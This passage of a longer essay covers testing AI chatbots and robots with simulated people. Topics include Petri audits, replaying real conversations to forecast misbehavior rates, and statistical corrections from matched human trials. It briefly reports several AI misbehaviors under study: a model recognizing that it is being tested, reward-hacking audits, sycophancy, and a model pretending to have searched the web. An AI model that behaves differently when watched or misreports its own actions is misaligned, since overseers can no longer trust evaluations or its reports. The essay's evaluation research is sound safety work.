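Researchers can also leave the conversation unchanged and intervene in the model. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes how Anthropic looked in Mythos Preview's internal activity for unspoken recognition that it was being tested, and studied the effect of suppressing that activity. This avoids the problem that simulated messages are signs of a test. But the same activity may also help the model notice that a request is odd or dangerous, so suppressing it could make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated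 to recognizing the test. Researchers could check for this by suppressing some unrelated activity equally strongly and comparing the results.

### Scoring the realism of automated audits

Many of these audits use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic created, and SIM-VAIL is also built on it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which comes with over 170 starting scenarios. A language model called the auditor plays the simulated person in conversation with the agent under test. It also simulates the agent's tools, and so creates much of the world around that person. A judge model scores the transcript.

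In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks at every turn whether the auditor is behaving realistically. Anthropic expected this to also reduce cases where the model recognizes the simulation without saying so, but had no concrete evidence of how large that effect was.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism with a win rate, which is how often a judge who sees one audit transcript and one real transcript picks the audit as the real one. Perfectly realistic audits would win 50% of the time. Audits for reward hacking won 4.6% of the time. They won 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code, yet the agents' rate of cheating didn't change significantly. Recognition may have had little effect on cheating in those models, or the audits may still have been too easy to spot, since 32.8% is well below 50%.

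The win rate measures recognition only indirectly, because the judge compares a simulated transcript with a real one, while the agent under test has only one conversation to go on as it unfolds. The order of the transcripts can also change the judge's verdict, so testers need to balance the order.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports on models trained or prompted to write user messages that are harder to distinguish from those in WildChat. Individual messages became more realistic, but whole audits for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) remained as easy to spot as before. The researchers attribute this to the harmful scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations.

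Some cues that a person is simulated are hard to avoid. A test of how a chatbot handles a suicidal teenager has to include one, and most real conversations don't. The tester can at least make everything else ordinary. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes an addition called Dish, which runs audits with the agent's actual system prompt and surrounding software.

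### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues use real conversations instead of simulating the person. They pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for each type of misbehavior. The share of replies that contain misbehavior is their forecast of the rate after release.

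The new model therefore answers real people's words, with their typing errors, moods and half-explained problems, in their real proportions. Replay also leaves few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones, and its reasoning mentioned being tested slightly less often in replay than in real use. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations in this comparison. A new model has to continue from another model's replies, which might make it more likely to classify the conversation as a test.

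Replay can't show how the person would have reacted to the new reply. If the old model gave a diagnosis and the new one asks about other symptoms, nobody knows what the patient would have answered. Recorded pedestrians have the same weakness. Replay avoids the problem by scoring only one reply, so it can catch a chatbot that gives bad advice in the tenth turn of a real conversation, but not one whose own earlier replies would have taken the conversation in a different direction.

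Williams and colleagues simulated further turns in preliminary experiments, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. This is weaker evidence about harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence, because they labeled only the final reply in their checks.

Replay would also make the two-by-two comparison much easier to run, at least for single replies. A developer could take the same real conversation and have a user simulator rewrite the last message, add a line about a benchmark, or do both. The earlier messages would still be real, so the comparison would cover only the last one. None of these studies measured all four rates.

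Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because a tester can't let an unreleased agent cancel real bookings to find out whether it cancels the wrong ones. Williams and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. At first, the imitations passed for real 11.6% of the time. They passed 49.5% of the time once the model had the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. That is almost the ideal 50%, at which the judge can only guess which responses are real. But the judge was also GPT-5.4, and another judge might spot differences that it missed. OpenAI has since used replay of employees' coding sessions to forecast misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra.

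### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

OpenAI checked the ChatGPT forecasts after each release by applying the same measurements to real conversations. Across three releases and 20 types of misbehavior, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. However, some types of misbehavior are far more common than others, so assuming that the rates would not change might also have produced a high correlation.

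The researchers tested that assumption for GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts before looking at the real data, though they had updated the method after the release. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 types, but its average accuracy was no better. It beat forecasts based on a standard set of difficult prompts for 6 of the 9 types those prompts covered.

Replay was more useful when behavior changed. It beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Across the releases, the difficult prompts gave a prediction for 13 such changes. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the prompts did so for 7. But a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change, and so can't tell which forecasts to trust.

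The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A company with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model and then exceeded that limit.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Any remaining difference from real use had to come from the replay software and its tools, which explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect technical set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Conversations with GPT-5.2 were therefore a fairly good substitute for conversations with GPT-5.4. But the two models are similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities.

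Detecting rare harms takes a great many replays. By the 3/n rule, after 100,000 replies without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat for the topics they find hardest to discuss.

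Outside testers don't have access to recent ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. The forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when its users were talking to much weaker models, so it probably lacks some of what people now ask chatbots to do.

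## Measuring the gap and correcting for it with human trials

OpenAI could check its replay forecasts only after it had released each model. A developer who wants to know earlier how far to trust a simulated person has to run some trials with real people. Such trials are always scarce, so it helps to plan them in this order:

1. Fix the claim: which harm, to whom, from which version of the agent.
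2. Choose the real people to compare with.
3. Put real and simulated people through the same cases.
4. Compare harm rates, rankings and subgroups.
5. Correct the simulated estimate.
6. State where the corrected estimate holds.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its feeding robot presses the spoon too hard against people who have had a stroke. It has to define "too hard" as a number, such as 10 newtons, and "how often" as a rate, such as the share of meals in which this happens at least once. It also has to decide how much error it can accept. If it would redesign the spoon when the robot pressed too hard in 25% of meals but not in 15%, an estimate of 20% plus or minus 10 points is too imprecise to be useful. Writing these choices down before the trials also makes it harder to switch later to a measure that makes the robot look safer.

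### Choosing the real people

| Human reference | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid role-players | Many people doing exactly the same task | The need or illness itself, and anything to lose |
| People in virtual reality | Real movements and timing, without danger | Touch, and probably much of the fear |
| Consenting users | Their own bodies, needs and habits | People too ill or wary to volunteer, and serious harms |
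| Deployment logs | Real requests in their real proportions | Reactions to a new agent, and what happened afterwards |

Chatbot trials usually use role-players because they are easy to find. Zhou and colleagues recruited people to play τ-bench customers from a general pool of paid online workers, with an average age of 39. One task was to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, though presumably none of the workers wanted to make that trip.

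Role-players are stand-ins too, so a simulation that matches them doesn't necessarily match people in need. Suppose the robot presses too hard in 5% of meals with simulated patients, 7% with healthy volunteers acting as patients, and 15% with people who have had a stroke. Checking the simulation against the volunteers would show a gap of 2 percentage points, but the gap with stroke patients is 10. Recruiting more volunteers would only measure the 2-point gap more precisely, so the company would learn more from a few dozen stroke patients.

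Virtual reality, as in *Assistive VR Gym*, works well for measuring where and when people move, but it can't show whether a spoon hurts them. For a physical robot, trials with consenting users come closest to real use. But the company can't ethically expose those users to the harms it most wants to count, and if a nurse stands by with a stop button, the results apply only to supervised feeding.

Logs show people pursuing their own goals. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used logs of 351 sessions in which 348 people, working in 23 languages, had agents build things such as web apps and games. When something broke, the real users in their examples described a symptom or pasted in an error message. One simulated user instead named the programming mistake and said how to fix it. The simulator behind that user put code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did.

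Logs can also improve the simulated person. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against different simulated users, then tested the assistants with real people. Giving a role-playing language model a persona led to a better assistant, but training a simulator on real users' messages from WildChat led to a better one still.

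### Running matched cases

In a matched case, a real and a simulated person go through the same task with the same agent, and the tester scores both the same way. For the feeding robot, the company could measure each volunteer's height, torso length and neck movement, build a simulated patient with those values, and serve both the same meal. Chance affects any single meal, so the company should run the simulated patient several times and use the average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did something similar with a robot arm that moves toy kitchen items. For each real starting position, they ran 20 simulated trials from points within a two-centimeter square.

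The volunteers should be a random sample of the people the claim covers. The company can still test more of the people for whom it trusts the simulation least, provided it weights the results. If people with a tremor are 10% of users but half of the volunteers, each of their results should count 0.2 times and everyone else's 1.8 times. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies ways to choose up to 100 real-robot trials that vary in camera angle, table height and object position. Choosing the most informative trials can reduce the number needed, but a plain average of their results may be biased.

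The company can't use the same human data to tune the simulated person and to test how realistic it is. If it adjusts the stiffness of the simulated neck until the forces match those from 50 volunteers, that match doesn't show how well the simulation fits anyone else. Data used to pick the best of several simulators can't be used to test the winner either. It's safest to split the data by person, so that no one's data is used for both tuning and testing, because two meals eaten by the same woman are likely to be similar.

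Most of the human data should probably go to correcting the simulation's errors rather than to training it. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), language models answered surveys in place of people. When 1,000 human answers were available, the final estimates were most accurate with 200 used to train the model and 800 to correct its errors.

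### When success carries over and violations don't

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly the danger of checking only success rates, although its test included no simulated person. It tested robot arms on household tasks such as opening drawers and moving tableware. A violation was a broken safety rule, such as knocking over an object, so the results bear on injuries to people only by analogy. But as with a feeding robot, harm depends on the details of contact.

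The researchers ran three control policies in simulation and on a real arm. In the Clutter task, the arm had to pick an object out of crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the Cabinet task, it had to open a drawer under a similar rule. Each policy did both tasks in the original scene and in changed scenes, where the target looked different or the objects had moved. This gave twelve matched combinations, or cells, each with 30 trials in simulation and 30 on the real arm.

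Across the twelve cells, simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, meaning success without a violation. For violations, the correlation was 0.09. The counts, added up over the three policies, show how different the two measures were:

| 90 trials per row | Successes, simulated | Successes, real | Violations, simulated | Violations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
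| Clutter, original | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Cabinet, original | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Cabinet, changed | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 131 | 134 | 46 | 123 |

The simulation matched the total number of successes almost exactly but missed nearly two thirds of the violations. Clutter was the worst case. In the main benchmark, four trained policies had also completed 3,300 simulated Clutter trials without a violation, which by the 3/n rule puts the simulated rate below 0.1%. On the real arm, 57 of 180 trials had violations.

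A likely explanation is that success depends mostly on skill. A policy has to find, reach and grip the object both in simulation and in reality, so the strongest policy tends to come first in both. Whether a glass topples when the gripper brushes past depends on friction, the glass's weight distribution and a few millimeters of aim. A simulator that gets these details wrong may change the number of toppled glasses for every policy without changing how the policies rank.

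In this comparison, safe success mostly measured success rather than safety. In simulation, 127 of the 131 successes were safe, so the counts of successes and safe successes were nearly equal. On the real arm, 32 of the 134 successes involved a violation.

Even the ranking by violations failed. In the changed Cabinet scenes, policies called π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6 had 4, 6 and 9 violations in simulation, and 19, 14 and 4 on the real arm. GR00T may have looked safe there because it did so little, since it opened the drawer in only 3 of 30 trials. For the main benchmark, Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate in two:

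violation rate = share of trials in which the robot touches a task object × violation rate in those trials

Before training on their demonstrations, π0.5 touched something in 41% of trials and broke a rule in 54% of those, or 22% of all trials. After training, it touched something in 84% of trials and broke a rule in 21% of those, or 18% of all trials. The overall rate fell only slightly because the robot touched things about twice as often, though it was much less likely to break a rule when it did. A tester can split a feeding robot's harm rate the same way, by counting how often the spoon reaches the mouth and how often it causes harm when it does.

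Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since software applied the rules in simulation while an operator judged the real trials by eye, or from the scenes, which matched only approximately. The ranking by safe success was correct in all four settings, but all four involved the same three policies, so this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. A random ranking of three policies would be correct one time in six.

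*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports even better agreement on robots' success, with a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies across 90 matched sessions. The predictions came from a model that generates video of the results of a robot's actions. The model received the sequence of actions for each session, so the test didn't show how a policy would respond to the simulated scene. The test also didn't count harms.

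### Rankings and groups of chatbot users

For chatbots, a simulated user who behaves more like a person doesn't necessarily rank agents better. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 real conversations with nine models on math tutoring and document writing. Giving simulated users a profile of a real user's knowledge and writing style raised the rank correlation with human judgments from 0.61 to 0.77, at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation.

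Zhou, Hsu and colleagues later compared that simulator with five others. It put about 30 of 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. The simulator with the highest overall score resembled real users more closely but matched their order for about 26 pairs. The same language model labeled both real and simulated reactions as approving or critical, so some of this agreement may come from the labeling.

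One of their examples shows how a ranking can go wrong. A simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. The first agent made the images and the second only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results perfect.

Averages can also hide a minority of faulty simulated users. In another experiment, the researchers replaced some simulated users with ones told to approve broken work. Even when half the users had these instructions, none of the researchers' four measures of group behavior beat chance at telling the mixed groups from unaltered ones. Testers therefore need to examine individual conversations as well as totals, and compare harm rates for each group of people the claim covers. Comparing groups requires more volunteers, because dividing 200 people into four equal groups roughly doubles the margin of error for each.

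### Correcting the estimate

Once a company has matched cases, it can use them to correct a large simulated test. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the standard method, prediction-powered inference, in 2023:

corrected rate = simulated rate over all N simulated cases + average of (human result − simulated result) over n matched cases

The result is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The correction is right on average however bad the simulation is, provided the matched cases are a random sample of the same population as the others. What a bad simulation costs is precision. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as:

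variance = Var(simulated)/N + Var(human − simulated)/n

With human trials alone, the variance of the estimate would be Var(human)/n. A company can make the simulations' contribution to the variance tiny by running more of them, so combining simulations with human trials helps if the differences between matched human and simulated results vary less than the human results do.

Suppose 200 stroke patients each eat one meal with the feeding robot, and the company simulates the same 200 meals plus 10,000 others. The spoon presses too hard in 40 of the real meals, 30 of the matched simulated ones and 14% of the 10,000. Here are two ways the matched results could have turned out:

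| Spoon presses too hard on | Good simulator | Poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Both the real and the simulated patient | 26 | 8 |
| Only the real patient | 14 | 32 |
| Only the simulated patient | 4 | 22 |
| Neither | 156 | 138 |

The corrected rate is 14% + (20% − 15%) = 19% in both columns. With the good simulator, the differences have a variance of 0.0875, and the 95% margin of error is 4.2 points. The human trials alone would give 20% with a margin of 5.5 points. To reduce that margin to 4.2 points without the simulator, the company would need about 356 human trials, 156 more than it ran.

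With the poor simulator, the variance of the differences is 0.2675 and the margin is 7.2 points. That margin is wider than the company would get by ignoring the simulation, and no better than 119 human trials alone would give. The overall rates are identical in the two columns, so the company can tell which kind of simulator it has only from the matched results. The correlation between real and simulated results is 0.70 in the first column and 0.07 in the second.

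### How much correlation is enough

*PPI++* (2023) limits the damage by giving the simulation a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate over N cases − simulated rate over matched cases)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight is about 0.77 for the good simulator and 0.08 for the poor one. Chen and colleagues show that, with the best weight and plenty of simulated cases, the number of human trials needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.70 reduces the number by about half, and a correlation of 0.07 reduces it by half a percent.

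But the company has to estimate the weight from the same scarce human trials. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed results, weighting beats human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 trials and 0.07 for 200. Using the same trials to choose the weight and calculate the margin also tends to make the margin too small. The usual remedy is to choose the weight on one half of the trials and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

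In practice, the savings have been modest. Badithela and colleagues used the original method on 60 matched trials with their robot arm. It saved just over 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72, and just over 20% at 0.59. The squares of those correlations would suggest savings of 52% and 35%, but the researchers did not tune the weight and used a stricter interval that holds even for small samples. In the second case, running more than about 500 extra simulations made almost no further difference.

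A third result, which may matter more to anyone testing for harm, is that the correlation of 0.59 depended on one starting position. That simulation covered four positions, one of which was hard both in simulation and in reality. When the researchers left that position out, the correlation dropped to about −0.05. The simulation could tell hard cases from easy ones but couldn't predict which of the easier ones would go wrong. A simulated patient might similarly help predict that people with severe tremors will have trouble, but not which other people will.

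Language models answering surveys have done worse. Krsteski and colleagues tested them on daily calorie intake and two opinion questions. Uncorrected, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight on the simulation, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. But the average weights were only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected figures were mostly the human average. In the best case, the simulation was worth 14 extra human answers. With a fixed weight of 1, every method did worse than the 100 human answers alone. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) applies the tuned correction to all the prompted survey simulators it compares.

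Applying one correction to everybody can also make the estimate for a subgroup less accurate. In the calorie survey, it reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. If the claim is about women, the company needs enough matched cases with women to correct the estimate for them separately.

### How many people a rare harm needs

To estimate a harm rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3.84 × p(1 − p)/d² human trials. The table sets the margin at half the rate, so an estimate of 1% has a range of 0.5% to 1.5%. It also shows how many human trials a tester would save with a very good simulator, one that in matched cases predicts harm for 80% of the people who are harmed and only 1% of those who aren't.

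| True harm rate | Human trials alone | With the simulator | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 42 | 69% |
| 1% | 1,520 | 990 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 15,400 | 14,500 | 6% |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row, but false alarms make up a larger share of its warnings as the harm gets rarer. At a rate of 0.1%, 10 of 10,000 people come to harm. The simulator catches 8 of them and raises about 100 false alarms. So the method helps least with rare, serious harms, where developers would most like to avoid human trials.

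With too few human trials, the correction can also give an impossible result. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that 300 human trials will contain no harm. If that happens and the simulated rate is 1.1% overall and 1.5% in the matched cases, the untuned correction gives a harm rate of −0.4%. The company should then drop the simulation and report only what the 300 harmless trials support, which is a harm rate of at most about 1%.

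### When the trials aren't possible

Few companies can run 15,000 human trials, and none should run them if the harm is choking. One option is to measure a precursor, a more frequent event that can lead to the harm. For a feeding robot, this could be the spoon pressing with a force above the limit. For a medical chatbot, it could be a wrong dose in a reply. If the spoon exceeds the force limit in 5% of meals, 300 real meals will contain about 15 cases, enough to estimate that rate to within 2.5 percentage points.

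Calculating an injury rate from this also requires the chance that such a force injures someone, which has to come from other evidence, such as clinical records. If the plausible range for that chance is 0.2% to 2%, the injury rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 meals, and serving more meals will hardly narrow it. Precursors also miss harms that happen in other ways, such as choking on food that was delivered gently. Researchers still have to measure precursors with real people, because a simulation can get those wrong too. The toppled objects in ManiGuard were precursors of a sort.

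Staged release spreads the remaining risk over time, which does more to limit the damage from a bad product than to prove that a product is safe. The company might start with 30 users, then add 300 and then 3,000, and stop if anyone is injured. If the robot injures 1% of users, releasing it to 3,000 people at once would injure about 30. With the stages, there is a 96% chance that an injury stops the release before the last group. If the rate is 0.1%, the release will probably reach the last group, where the robot would injure about three people if nobody stopped the release.

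Staging works only if the company discovers injuries before the next stage begins and has committed to its stopping rule in advance. The first users also need to resemble the later ones. Results from thirty enthusiasts with good head control are weak evidence of how safe the robot will be in a nursing home. When a nurse steps in to stop the robot, the company should count that as a precursor to injury, since later users may have no nurse. For a harm that is unacceptable even once, such as a death, staging is a poor substitute for a design that rules it out.

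After release, the company still has to look for incidents, and it needs to know how many people used the product and how many harms went unreported. Five reports from 100,000 chatbot conversations suggest a rate of 1 in 20,000, but if users report only one harm in ten, the true rate is 1 in 2,000. The company can estimate the share of harms that went unreported by asking a random sample of users who have agreed to be contacted what happened after they closed the app. It can also use the answers to test the simulated users' predictions, which it should have recorded before release.

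### Saying where the estimate holds

In the example with the good simulator, the company could say that its robot will press too hard in about 15% to 23% of meals. This estimate applies to stroke patients like the 200 volunteers, eating the same kinds of food with the same version of the software. It doesn't extend to people with Parkinson's disease or to a faster arm, even if the simulator can represent both, because nobody has measured the correction for either. In ManiGuard's Clutter task, small changes to the objects made the simulation miss far more violations.

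Comparing a new version of the robot with the old one requires matched cases. Ideally, the same volunteers try both versions, in random order. The company then needs a simulation that predicts how each person's results differ between the versions. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can predict this difference well while predicting either result only moderately well. The reverse also happens, so a simulator that passed its check on the old robot may still be unable to show whether the new one is safer.
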